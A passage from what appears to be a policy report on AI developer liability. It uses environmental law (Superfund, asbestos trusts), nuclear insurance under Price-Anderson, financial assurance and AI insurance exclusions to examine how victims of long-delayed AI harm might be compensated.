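| Monday, April 9 | Earliest completion date if the notice lacked a key valuation, and OpenAI supplied it only on March 19 |

Delaware's attorney general would also get 21 days' notice. Neither agreement requires OpenAI to tell the public in advance, although a listed company would normally have to disclose a change of control within four business days after it happened.

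Three weeks is very short compared with the more than a year Jennings took to review the 2025 restructuring. Bonta's office took about a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). In 2035, the California attorney general reviewing the deal would probably have been elected the previous November and taken office in January. Paragraph 20 lets the office hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but those experts would have only days to estimate the value of control of one of the world's most powerful companies.

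Neither attorney general could veto the deal. To stop it, one of them would have to ask a judge for an emergency order, probably arguing that the Foundation's directors had breached their duties to the mission. If most of the directors still sat on both boards, they would be freeing themselves from the Foundation's power to remove them, which would give a judge good reason to examine the deal more closely than usual. A Foundation director who had voted against the deal might also be able to sue, but most members of the public could not.

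If the deal went through, the memorandum would remain in effect, but with much less to enforce. The safety committee's approval right might survive, because it comes from a separate contract. The mission-only rule would remain in the company's charter, but the company could then delete it without the Foundation's approval. The attorney general could argue that deleting it breached the memorandum, but the Foundation would have no power to restore it. The deletion might also come without warning, because paragraph 19 requires notice only when the Foundation is about to consent.

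## How does environmental law reach conduct from decades ago?

From about 1947 to 1977, General Electric (GE) released PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, into the Hudson River in New York. In 1980, three years after the releases stopped, Congress passed the law that made GE clean up the river. GE dredged the riverbed between 2009 and 2015, spent more than $1 billion, and may still have to do more.

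Few American laws reach further into the past than the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), usually called Superfund after the trust fund it created. But it works much better for recovering the cost of cleaning up land than for compensating people who fall ill.

### Who pays for an old dump?

CERCLA liability is strict, so the government does not have to prove that a polluter was careless. It is retroactive, so it covers waste that companies dumped before Congress passed the law in 1980. It is usually joint. If waste from several companies has mixed and nobody can sensibly divide the damage, the government can collect the whole cleanup cost from any one of them, and that company can then sue the others for their shares.

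The government can pursue the site's current owner, anyone who owned or ran it when the waste went in, companies that arranged for the disposal, and haulers who chose the site. With so many possible defendants, at least one is likely to be solvent decades later. Suppose ten firms sent drums to a dump in 1965 and nine have since closed. The tenth may owe the full $50 million clean-up cost, even if it sent only 5% of the drums.

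Courts sometimes divide cleanup costs among the responsible parties. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), two railroads had leased a small plot to a chemical distributor that later went out of business. The Supreme Court accepted a trial judge's estimate that the railroads were responsible for 9% of the contamination, so they did not have to pay the distributor's share.

### Time limits that start with the clean-up

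CERCLA's time limits for recovering clean-up costs are counted from the clean-up work, however long ago the pollution happened. For a short-term removal, such as carting away leaking drums, the government has three years to sue after finishing the work. For a permanent remedy, it has six years from the start of physical construction at the site. If it wins, the court also declares the defendant liable for future costs, so the government can recover them without proving liability again.

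Neville Chemical made chemicals in Santa Fe Springs, California, for 35 years and contaminated the soil and groundwater. It built extraction wells in April 1994, California approved its clean-up plan in May 1995, and the state sued to recover its own costs in September 2000. The company argued that the six-year limit for suing began when it built the wells, which would have made the state about five months late. The Ninth Circuit held that the six years could not begin before the state approved the final plan, as FindLaw's *Ninth Circuit Adopts “Bright-Line” Statute of Limitations Standard* explains. The Second Circuit (2006), a federal appeals court in New York, refused to adopt such a rule in a dispute over an old landfill, and the claimant lost because he had sued too late.

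Even the stricter version gives plaintiffs more time to sue than contract law does. The hospital in the earlier example lost its contract claim in 2032, two years before a thief exploited the developer's weaker security. Under a rule like CERCLA's, the time limit would not have started running until somebody began repairing the damage.

### Settlements that stay open

If a remedy leaves hazardous substances at a site, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must check at least every five years that the remedy still protects people and the environment. The law sets no end date for these reviews. In its 2019 review of the Hudson, the EPA concluded it needed more years of data on fish to judge whether GE's dredging had worked.

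Companies that settle want the government to promise never to sue them over the site again. CERCLA requires most of these promises to include a reopener, which excludes conditions that the EPA did not know about when it certified the work as complete. The EPA usually adds a second reopener for new information showing that the remedy does not protect people. Minor contributors can often pay extra for a final release. The agency certified GE's dredging in 2019 but kept the right to demand more work.

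A reopener can have its own deadline. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, a 1991 settlement let Alaska and the federal government ask Exxon for up to $100 million more for damage that nobody could have foreseen, but only between September 2002 and September 2006. The two governments asked for about $92 million just before that period ended. In 2015 they dropped the claim without collecting anything.

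The accuracy condition in OpenAI's memorandum with California is a little like a reopener, but it covers facts OpenAI withheld or got wrong, not dangers that neither side knew about.

### The gap in the federal discovery rule

CERCLA pays for cleaning up land and water but gives people made sick by hazardous waste no right to sue for damages. *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger*, a law review comment (Barclay, 2015), reports that Congress considered adding that right in 1980 but met strong opposition and set up a study group instead. In 1982 the group reported that diseases from hazardous waste could take thirty years or more to appear. It urged states to adopt the discovery rule and repeal their statutes of repose.

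In 1986 Congress imposed the first of these reforms itself. Under 42 U.S.C. 9658, a state's limitation period for injury or property damage from a hazardous release cannot start before the claimant knew, or should have known, that the substance caused the harm. Section 9658 does not mention statutes of repose, and courts disagreed for years about whether it overrode them.

The question reached the Supreme Court in *CTS v. Waldburger* (2014). According to the opinion on FindLaw, CTS Corporation's electronics plant in Asheville, North Carolina, stored the solvent trichloroethylene until 1985. CTS sold the site in 1987 with a promise that it was environmentally sound. Residents learned from the EPA in 2009 that their well water was contaminated, and sued in 2011. They were within the state's three-year limitation period, because the federal rule started it in 2009. But North Carolina also had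 a ten-year statute of repose, which had ended their claims in 1997, 12 years before they learned of the contamination.

The Court ruled 7–2 for CTS. Justice Anthony Kennedy pointed out that section 9658 uses the term "statute of limitations" four times and never uses "statute of repose," although the study group had distinguished between the two. The section also pauses the time limit for children, which would be strange if it covered repose periods, because those normally can't be paused.

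In dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the ruling "gives contaminators an incentive to conceal the hazards they have created" until the time limit expires, as SCOTUSblog reported. Barclay thinks this fear is exaggerated because only five states had a statute of repose that might apply, polluters cannot control when a disease appears, and legislatures can make exceptions for concealment. The second reason is less reassuring for AI because a developer often holds the only detailed records of what its model did, and so has much more influence over when outsiders discover a defect.

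North Carolina's legislature responded within about three weeks by exempting groundwater pollution from the statute of repose, explaining that it had never meant the cut-off to apply to such cases. The exemption came too late for some of the people it was meant to help.

### Reopening the Camp Lejeune claims

Between 1953 and 1987, Marines and their families at Camp Lejeune, a base in North Carolina, drank water containing industrial solvents and benzene. Many had already sued the federal government when the Supreme Court ruled in *Waldburger*, and Legal Planet (2014) noted that their cases were at stake too. Later that year, a federal appeals court held in *Bryant v. United States* that North Carolina's new exemption could not revive them. The court reasoned that once the ten years had passed, the defendant had a vested right not to be sued, which the state could not take away.

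But the defendant was the federal government, so Congress could give up the government's protection. The Camp Lejeune Justice Act, signed on August 10, 2022, set aside the old limitation and repose periods. People who had spent at least 30 days at the base while the water was contaminated got two years to file a claim with the Navy, and could go to court if the Navy did not settle within six months. The Act also eased the burden of proof by requiring claimants to show only that the water was at least as likely as not to have caused the illness.

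Roll Call's *Settlement of Camp Lejeune case shows dilemma facing many victims* (2026) gives these figures from a Justice Department filing of September 14, 2026.

| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
| Claims filed with the Navy | 408,500 |
| Settlement offers | 3,637, worth $1.08 billion |
| Payments | $872 million to 2,822 people |
| Lawsuits | 3,784 |

Four years after Congress reopened the Camp Lejeune claims, the government had paid about 0.7% of them, at an average of roughly $309,000 each. The Congressional Budget Office thinks the total cost could reach $21 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Speeds Up Millions in Payouts to Some Camp Lejeune Victims*.

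Most of the payments come from a simplified program that started in September 2023. Claimants do not have to prove that the water caused their tumor, but they do need records of their diagnosis and of when they lived at the base. For kidney cancer, for instance, the program pays $150,000 for less than a year at the base, $300,000 for one to five years, and $450,000 for longer, with another $100,000 if the disease was fatal.

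Many claimants do not have those records. The Justice Department's *Notice of CLJA Settlement Status Pursuant to Court Order* (2026) says that in June only about 13,000 claims alleged a qualifying disease and included at least three supporting documents. Of those, more than 88% had too little evidence, and fewer than 2% had enough for the Navy to recommend a settlement. The two-year window probably made this worse by encouraging law firms to file first and look for records later. The number of claims rose from about 93,000 when the Justice Department announced the program to more than 400,000. In November, Weston's *Camp Lejeune settlement dispute deepens over military records* (2026) reported that the two sides were still arguing over access to military records.

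The courts are not moving any faster. Judge James Dever said that trying a million potential claims one by one would take 1,923 years (WFAE (2026)). The first trial ended in October 2026 with no date for a ruling. A deadline for a framework to settle the remaining claims then passed without a public announcement (Weston (2026), *DOJ says it will not reconsider Camp Lejeune Elective Option determinations*).

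The Act has still helped some families. Mary Freshwater lived at the base in the late 1970s and early 1980s, lost two infant sons to birth defects, and died of leukemia in 2013. North Carolina's statute of repose would have ended any claim over the water by 1997. In September 2026 her daughter accepted $400,000 for Freshwater's death.

State legislatures have revived claims against private companies too. In 1986 New York replaced a rule that had started the limitation period at exposure, and gave victims of asbestos, the pregnancy drug DES and three other substances one year to bring claims that had already expired. The state's highest court upheld the revival in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). The federal constitution generally allows a legislature to revive an expired civil claim, but some state constitutions forbid it, and courts protect repose periods more strongly than limitation periods.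 People whose time runs out therefore can't rely on a revival law, and they need enough political support to get one passed.

### What happened when the Superfund taxes lapsed?

Some polluters cannot pay for cleanup because they have closed, gone bankrupt or disappeared. Congress created the Superfund trust fund partly for their sites. Taxes on crude oil, chemicals and, from 1987, large companies' income supplied 68% of the fund's revenue between 1980 and 1995, according to the law firm Proskauer.

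Congress let the taxes expire on December 31, 1995. The fund held about $3.8 billion in 1996 but had spent all of its tax receipts by the end of fiscal 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Ordinary taxpayers have since covered most of the program's appropriations, which were about $1.2 billion annually in the years before the taxes returned (Congressional Research Service, 2021).

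Polluters that the EPA could find still had to pay for their own sites, because the liability rules had no end date. The lapse mattered most where no solvent polluter was left. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that annual funding, adjusted for inflation, fell by nearly half between 1999 and 2013. The number of sites where crews finished building the clean-up works fell by 84% over the same period. Some of the remaining sites were larger and harder to clean, so the shortage of money does not explain the whole decline.

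Congress brought back two of the three taxes in separate laws, with different end dates. The dates for the chemical tax come from The Tax Adviser, and those for the petroleum tax come from the EPA (2025).

| Tax | Returned | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | July 1, 2022 | December 31, 2031 |
| Petroleum | January 1, 2023, at 16.4 cents a barrel instead of 9.7 | None |
| Large companies' income | Never; Congress repealed it in 2014 | Not applicable |

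Congress also let the EPA spend each year's receipts in the following year without a new appropriation. The petroleum tax now needs no renewal vote, but the chemical tax will expire in five years unless Congress extends it. An AI safety law could have the same weakness if it made developers permanently liable but relied on a temporary levy to pay its inspectors or the victims of bankrupt developers.

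### Asbestos and people who are not yet ill

Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs that typically appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. A shipyard worker who breathed dust from asbestos insulation in 1965 might have fallen ill in 2005, and by then the company that made the insulation might well have been bankrupt. By 2011, about 100 American companies had filed for bankruptcy at least partly because of asbestos claims.

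The best known is Johns-Manville, which filed in 1982 while it was still a profitable manufacturer. It faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected many more from people who did not yet know they were ill. Ordinary bankruptcy divides a company's assets among its existing creditors, so those future victims would have got nothing. The bankruptcy court approved a plan that moved all of the asbestos claims, present and future, to a separate trust. In 1994 Congress wrote a similar arrangement into section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code. It works as follows:

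1. The company gives the trust money and shares, including a right to take majority control in certain circumstances.
2. The judge appoints a lawyer to represent people who will fall ill later.
3. At least 75% of the current claimants who vote must approve the plan.
4. The judge orders everyone with an asbestos claim against the company, now or later, to seek payment only from the trust.
5. The trust must treat present and future claims in substantially the same way.

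The last rule means a trust can rarely pay in full. If it has $1 billion and expects $4 billion in claims over 40 years, it should pay each claimant 25% of the claim's value. Paying in full would use up the money on the first quarter of the claims. The Manville trust made roughly this mistake. It paid in full when it opened in 1988 and was nearly out of cash by 1990. After a reorganization it paid 10%, and in 2001 it cut that to 5%. At that rate, the family of someone with a $350,000 claim receives $17,500.

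The Government Accountability Office counted 60 asbestos trusts in 2011, with about $37 billion in assets. Since 1988 they had paid about $17.5 billion to people who would otherwise have had no one left to sue. The trusts exist because the companies still had valuable businesses when they filed for bankruptcy. Johns-Manville could go on selling building materials, but an AI developer whose main product had just caused a disaster might have very little to put into a trust. Requiring developers to set aside money before any harm occurs would reduce that problem.

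### How far does the comparison with AI go?

AI harm most resembles pollution in how long it can take to appear. A hidden flaw in a model, like a leaking drum, can do damage long after the company responsible has turned to other work. Defendants may also disappear, since young AI companies fail, merge and sell their models. CERCLA addresses this problem by making later owners and business partners liable as well. An AI version might cover a company that buys a model and keeps running it, or one that hosts the model for a failed developer.

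Tracing harm to its cause would be much harder with AI. Investigators can test the soil at a dump decades later, and mesothelioma is almost always caused by asbestos. An attacker who used AI in 2039 might leave no sign of which model helped, and the developer might have deleted the logs years before. Even if investigators identified the model, the victims would have to show that a safer one would have prevented or reduced the harm.

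The DES cases offer a partial solution. In *Hymowitz*, the women often could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took decades earlier, so the court made each manufacturer pay according to its share of the national market. That was reasonably fair because the pills were chemically the same, so a company with 10% of sales had probably caused about 10% of the injuries. But AI models differ greatly in safety. Under the same rule, a careful developer with 40% of the market would pay 40% of the damages, even if a reckless rival with 2% had probably caused most of the harm.

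Environmental claimants also have far more law to rely on. CERCLA covers clean-up costs, section 9658 helps many injured people, and states can add liability. The state AI laws in force mainly let officials seek penalties, so the family in the Tennessee example would depend on ordinary negligence and product liability law. Congress passed CERCLA only after families had to leave Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York built beside a chemical dump. Congress might also wait for an AI disaster, and could then make companies pay for past conduct.

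But some AI disasters would cause more harm than anyone could pay for. US transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million when they assess safety rules. On that basis, an AI-assisted pandemic that killed a million people would cause $13 trillion of harm, about 26 times OpenAI's implied value at its 2025 restructuring. Even if the victims' families could sue with no time limit, they would receive a few cents for each dollar of harm. For harm on this scale, the right to sue is useful mainly because it may make developers more careful, and the prospect of larger damages does less to deter a company that expects to go bankrupt anyway.

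### Is retroactive liability fair?

GE's use of PCBs was legal in the 1950s. Companies object that retroactive liability punishes them for breaking a rule that did not exist, when it is too late to change what they did, insure against the liability or raise prices to cover it. The objection is stronger under joint liability for a company that caused only a little of the pollution. Joint liability also leads to expensive arguments over who owes what. A 1992 study by the research institute RAND found that insurers spent 88% of their Superfund money on lawyers and other transaction costs rather than on cleanup.

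The Supreme Court accepted a version of the fairness objection in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998). A company that had left coal mining in 1965 challenged a 1992 law that made it pay for retired miners' health care. Five justices found the law unconstitutional as it applied to the company, but they disagreed about why, and lower courts have continued to uphold CERCLA.

Supporters reply that somebody has to pay for an old dump, usually either the company that saved money by using it or taxpayers and neighbors who gained nothing. The waste is also still dangerous, so the company is paying to end a present hazard as well as for something it did long ago. I find this argument persuasive for clean-up costs, especially if the company knew of the danger. Some asbestos manufacturers, for example, had medical evidence by the 1930s and kept it from their workers. I find the argument less persuasive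 for a small firm that followed the best advice of its time and now owes the shares of nine other firms that have closed.

If Congress passed a law in 2040 making AI developers liable for what they are doing now, they would have a weaker case than GE, because several have publicly warned that their technology could cause a catastrophe. But relying on those warnings could penalize candor, since a company that published detailed risk reports would supply more evidence against itself than one that said nothing. Congress could avoid most of the difficulty by legislating soon, since any model released before a law passes can only be covered retroactively. A law passed in 2027 would give developers notice of their liability for every model they released afterward, even if the harm took decades to appear.

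## How is money for distant duties secured in advance?

People can sue in time, prove their case and still collect nothing if the company that harmed them is insolvent. The patient in the earlier example, injured in 2034 after a thief stole a poorly guarded AI model, had until 2036 to sue for negligence. Suppose the patient wins $10 million, but the developer has gone bankrupt. Its lenders have first claim on its chips and buildings. After they are paid, $100 million remains for everyone else, whose claims total $2 billion. The patient receives 5 cents on the dollar, or $500,000, and normally cannot pursue the shareholders, who risked only what they invested.

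Insolvency also weakens the incentive to be careful. A developer worth $1 billion loses the same amount whether it causes $1 billion of harm or $100 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Some safety duties cost money long after a company stops earning any. If a developer promised to guard a dangerous model for 30 years and closed after 10, someone else would have to pay for the other 20.

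Financial assurance is money that a company must set aside, or a third party's guarantee that it must obtain, to pay for a future duty. Regulators usually require it while the company is still financially healthy.

### Who pays if the company fails?

The table lists the forms of assurance that owners of American hazardous-waste sites may use, as described in EPA's *Financial Assurance Requirements for Hazardous Waste Treatment, Storage and Disposal Facilities*.

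| Form | How it works | Who bears the loss if the company fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trust fund | The company pays into a separate fund over several years | The public, for whatever the fund still lacks |
| Surety bond | A surety company promises to do the work or pay for it | The surety, up to the limit of the bond |
| Letter of credit | A bank promises to pay if the company does not | The bank, up to the stated amount |
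| Insurance | An insurer covers the cost in return for premiums | The insurer, up to the limit of the policy |
| Parent guarantee | A parent or related company promises to pay | The guarantor, or the public if the whole group collapses |
| Self-bonding | The company shows that it is rich enough to pay | The public |

If a surety, bank or insurer fails too, the public again bears the loss. An insurer may also cancel a policy when the company stops paying premiums, which a company close to bankruptcy might well do.

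Self-bonding, which the EPA calls a financial test, costs a healthy company almost nothing. To guarantee $15 million of work this way, a site owner generally needs a tangible net worth of at least $90 million and either a sound credit rating or healthy financial ratios. The owner must send the regulator updated figures within 90 days of the end of each financial year. But a company can collapse between annual reports, and once it fails the test, few sureties will want to sell it a bond.

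The EPA has also struggled to check these promises. An audit by its inspector general, reported in InsuranceNewsNet's *EPA Lacks Control Over Site Cleanup Programs*, found $577 million of self-insurance that had expired and more than $6 billion that was insufficient or missing. *Self-Insurance for Companies With Multiple Cleanup Liabilities Presents Financial and Environmental Risks*, which the same office published in 2017, noted that some other federal agencies refuse to accept self-insurance.

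### Thirty years of care for hazardous waste

When a hazardous-waste landfill closes, its owner must keep testing the groundwater and repairing the cover, by default for 30 years. Johnson (2017) explains in *Guidelines for Evaluating the Post-Closure Care Period for Hazardous Waste Disposal Facilities* that the EPA never determined that 30 years would always be enough. Many wastes break down slowly or not at all, while the liners and covers that contain them wear out.

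Regulators can shorten or extend the period of care for each site, and the financial assurance must last as long as the duty of care. A regulator may extend the period just because the owner cannot supply enough data to show that the site is safe. The company therefore bears the risk of uncertainty, which a statute of repose places on the victim.

Extending the care period works only if the owner is still solvent. If care costs $500,000 a year and the regulator adds 20 years in year 29, the owner must guarantee another $10 million for a site that has earned nothing for almost three decades. Permits last at most ten years, so regulators have regular chances to spot trouble. Johnson recommends starting the final review at least 18 months before a permit or the care period ends.

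Neighbors who fall ill have much weaker protection. Owners must carry at least $1 million of liability coverage for sudden accidents and, at landfills and similar sites, $3 million for slow leaks. The EPA set those amounts in 1982, and the requirement applies only during a site's active life. Twenty years after closure, a landfill may still have guaranteed money for upkeep, such as mowing, but none to compensate a neighbor with cancer.

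### The coal companies that guaranteed themselves

Since 1977, federal law has required coal companies to restore the land they mine and to guarantee that the cost will be covered. The guarantee must last at least five years after the final replanting, or ten in dry areas such as Wyoming. Several states let large companies provide this guarantee themselves.

In May 2015, Wyoming told Alpha Natural Resources that it no longer qualified for self-bonding and had 90 days to replace $411 million of guarantees. Alpha filed for bankruptcy in August without replacing them. Arch Coal and Peabody Energy filed in January and April 2016. Wyoming settled for a priority claim on part of what each company had promised.

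| Company | Self-bonds in Wyoming | Part with priority in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Natural Resources | $411 million | $61 million |
| Arch Coal | $486 million | $75 million |
| Peabody Energy | About $728 million | $127 million |

If the companies had closed their mines, the state could have counted on about 16 cents for each dollar of restoration work. But the mines kept running, and the companies or their successors replaced the self-bonds with third-party guarantees. Taxpayers avoided the shortfall because lenders thought the businesses were worth saving. The Government Accountability Office later asked Congress to end the practice, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *GAO Urging Congress to End Self-Insurance for Coal Mines*.

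Third-party bonds are expensive and tie up capital, as coal companies argued, but much of the expense reflects a real risk of failure. Self-bonding passes that risk to the public without charging the company for it.

### Sixty years for reactors, 1,000 for uranium waste

The owner of an American nuclear reactor has up to 60 years after shutdown to dismantle it. The owner builds up a separate fund while the plant is earning money, and reports the balance to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) every two years, or every year as shutdown approaches. These reports allow the NRC to catch a shortfall early. After markets fell in 2008, the NRC asked the owners of 18 plants how they would make up their losses.

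A long deadline gives the fund time to grow and some of the radioactivity time to fade, but it also increases the chance that the owner will fail before the work is done. When Vermont Yankee closed in 2014, its fund held roughly $665 million against an estimated total cost of $1.24 billion. Its owner, Entergy, planned to let the money grow and finish the work in the 2070s. Instead it sold the plant in 2019 to NorthStar, a demolition specialist that promised to finish by 2030. NorthStar was a much smaller company, so Vermont negotiated extra guarantees before the sale.

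Uranium mills leave behind tailings, a sandy radioactive waste. Mill operators must cover the tailings with a barrier designed to last up to 1,000 years where reasonably achievable, and at least 200 years in any case. No company can credibly promise to inspect a site for that long, so the operator hands it to the government, usually the Department of Energy, for permanent surveillance and pays a one-time charge of at least $250,000 in 1978 dollars (roughly $1.3 million today). The minimum charge would yield $2,500 a year for inspections, also in 1978 dollars, at the assumed return of 1% a year above inflation.

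The arrangement depends on the government's willingness to keep inspecting, because the charge normally goes into the general Treasury and Congress must fund the inspections from its ordinary budget. Taxpayers also cover any repairs that cost more than expected. Thorium-230, one of the main radioactive elements in tailings, has a half-life of about 75,000 years, so the waste will be almost as dangerous at the end of the cover's design life as it is now.

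An operator can also fail before the handover. The Atlas Corporation went bankrupt in 1998 and left about 16 million tons of tailings beside the Colorado River at Moab, Utah. The money it had set aside covered only a small part of the work. The Department of Energy has since been moving the pile away from the river, at a cost of around $1 billion.

### How the Price-Anderson system works

Each of these funds pays for work that can be roughly estimated in advance. Nuclear accidents are much less predictable. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to guarantee compensation for victims and limit what the young nuclear industry could owe.

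The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current figures. Each nuclear plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all 95 large American reactors share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. After a $6 billion accident, for example, the plant's insurers would pay $500 million and the owners of the 95 reactors would pay about $58 million per reactor.

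Together the two layers provide about $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a 5% surcharge. Liability is capped at that amount, and Congress would decide whether to compensate victims further. Owners owe at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years.

The Act also deals with late claims. If the NRC declares a severe release an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the reactor owner must give up most legal defenses. It cannot argue that the limitation period has expired if the victim sues within three years of when they knew, or reasonably could have known, of the injury and its cause. In 1988 Congress removed the final cut-off of 20 years after the accident, so someone who developed cancer 35 years after a release could still sue.

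This protection is narrow. The NRC has never declared an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. In 1996 a federal appeals court held that Pennsylvania's two-year limit barred some claims from that accident. The waiver also refers only to a "statute of limitations", so after *CTS v. Waldburger* a reactor owner could argue that a state statute of repose still applies.

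Congress has extended the Act several times, most recently to December 31, 2065. That date limits only the NRC's power to cover new reactors, and a reactor already in the system stays covered for as long as it operates. The safety duties in the Great American AI Act, by contrast, would have ended for every developer after three years.

Supporters emphasize how quickly money becomes available. According to the NRC, money was available at Three Mile Island by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Payments eventually came to about $71 million, far below the first layer's limit, and no American accident has required money from the second layer.

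Critics call the cap a subsidy because reactor owners do not pay for insurance against the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that American liability for a similar accident would stop at $47.8 billion.

### Would it work for AI?

Writers on AI liability cite Price-Anderson because it addresses insolvency directly. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes making developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and requiring them to insure against that liability. The developer alone would be liable, so victims would not have to work out which of several companies to sue. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, favors Price-Anderson's shared second layer,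 which would give each developer a financial stake in how carefully its rivals behave.

But there are far fewer leading AI developers than reactors, so each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would have to pay $2.5 billion to raise the same $15 billion. A disaster caused by one model might also lead governments to suspend the other companies' models just as their payments came due. The nuclear industry faces the same risk. Japan, for example, shut down all its reactors after Fukushima.

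Defining the event that triggers payment would also be harder. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that everybody knows where the reactors are, while a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses at once. A law would have to specify in advance which failures count, how large the losses must be, and who decides. Otherwise the victims could spend years arguing about whether the fund should pay.

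The liability cap is the hardest part of the system to justify for AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which considers nuclear energy the closest parallel to frontier AI, points out that limiting liability does not limit the harm itself. Congress accepted a cap in 1957 because private companies would not build reactors without one. AI developers have a weaker case for a cap because they have raised hundreds of billions of dollars without one.

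### Insurers are backing away

In 2026 ordinary insurers moved away from covering AI, the opposite of what mandatory cover would require. More than 60 American insurance groups filed to exclude AI from business policies, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April, according to CSIS. Standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies took effect in January. One insurer's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because a claimant mentioned AI in a complaint.

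*Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that AI exclusions in insurance policies were still spreading in November. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally said that many companies had lost cover without realizing it. Her company sells data to insurers and so benefits from the concern. The chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if the exclusions became too broad (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

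American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents too, but the Price-Anderson Act provided replacement cover, and nothing comparable yet exists for AI. A few specialist insurers sell AI policies, mostly with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, less than the private insurance at a single nuclear plant. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

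Developers also pass risk to their customers. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit the company's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the hospital had paid $200,000 for the year, it could recover no more than that under the contract, even if the theft cost more. The cap would not bind the injured patient, who never signed the contract.

Some of the alarm may be excessive. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks. However, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from policies not designed for them, according to an industry study reported by Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Insurers that discover this exposure can exclude it at the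 next renewal. Under a claims-made policy, the exclusion would also leave later claims over older models without cover.

### Pricing a risk with no loss record

An insurer with no past claims to go on can only guess what to charge for covering a rare AI catastrophe. Suppose a developer wants $10 billion of cover. If the chance of a full loss is 1 in 1,000 each year, the insurer would pay an average of $10 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 100, the average is $100 million. Ten years without a disaster would barely help to tell the two apart, because the chance of that is 99% in the first case and 90% in the second.

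Smaller losses are also hard to price. CSIS contrasts the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada lost because its chatbot gave a customer false information with the $25 million the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake of its executives. Insurers also rarely know how their customers use AI, so the companies taking the greatest risks may be the most eager to buy insurance.

Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had a record of losses, and priced coverage for reactors that had never melted down. They can charge more when they have little evidence, and a developer could then lower its premium by letting outsiders test its models. I think he is right about losses that an insurer could pay. As he concedes, the argument fails for the largest catastrophes, because an insurer that would go bankrupt anyway has little reason to price them accurately.

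Experience with cyber insurance is discouraging, even for ordinary losses. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers will make AI companies safer. In their study of the cyber market, summarized by CSIS, they found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and seldom enforced serious security requirements. A law requiring AI developers to buy insurance would increase demand, but it would not by itself stop them from choosing the most lenient insurer.

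### Proposals to make developers set money aside

The frontier AI laws in California and New York do not require developers to carry insurance or provide any other financial assurance. Weil wants Congress to add a liability insurance requirement to the FRONTIER Act, so that insurers with their own money at risk would assess developers. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that the insurers were solvent. For harms too large for private insurers, he would rely on shared payments among developers, government support and other rules.

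CSIS would start by collecting data on AI incidents and have Congress prepare a federal backstop for later. Its study received funding from Fathom, which promotes the outside verifiers that Weil criticizes, but CSIS and Weil both accept the need for layers of coverage. The study cites a sketch from an industry report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, in which private insurance would pay first, up to about $500 million, followed by a shared fund in the low tens of billions and then the government. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that AI policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030, but only if insurers coordinate. For catastrophes, it suggests catastrophe bonds or an insurer that the developers own jointly.

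AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains how a catastrophe bond for AI would work. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a regular return. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, the investors lose their money, which pays for the damage. Regulators could make a minimum amount of this cover a condition of a developer's license. Because the separate entity holds the money, it would still be available if the developer went bankrupt. But catastrophe bonds usually last only three or four years, so a developer would have to keep finding new investors, including after a frightening near miss.

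The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme AI risks, focuses on liability instead. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes and give victims six years from discovering their injury to sue. However, developers of models whose weights anyone can download would be liable for harm from later uses and altered versions only for five years after release. The summary lists no duty to carry insurance or set money aside, so a victim could sue within the six years and still find that the company had no money to pay damages.

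## How do pension promises stay enforceable for decades?

In December 1963, the car maker Studebaker closed its main plant, in South Bend, Indiana, and soon ended the pension plan for its hourly workers. About 3,600 workers who had reached 60 received full pensions. Roughly 4,000 younger workers, many with decades of service, received about 15% of what they had expected, according to the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), the federal insurer of private pensions. Nearly 3,000 received nothing, according to the Labor Department's *Studebaker plant closes*.

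Studebaker had not broken any law. When it set up its pension plan in 1950, it gave workers credit for their earlier years at the company and planned to pay for that credit over 30 years. The plant closed after 13 years, and the workers could claim only what was in the fund.

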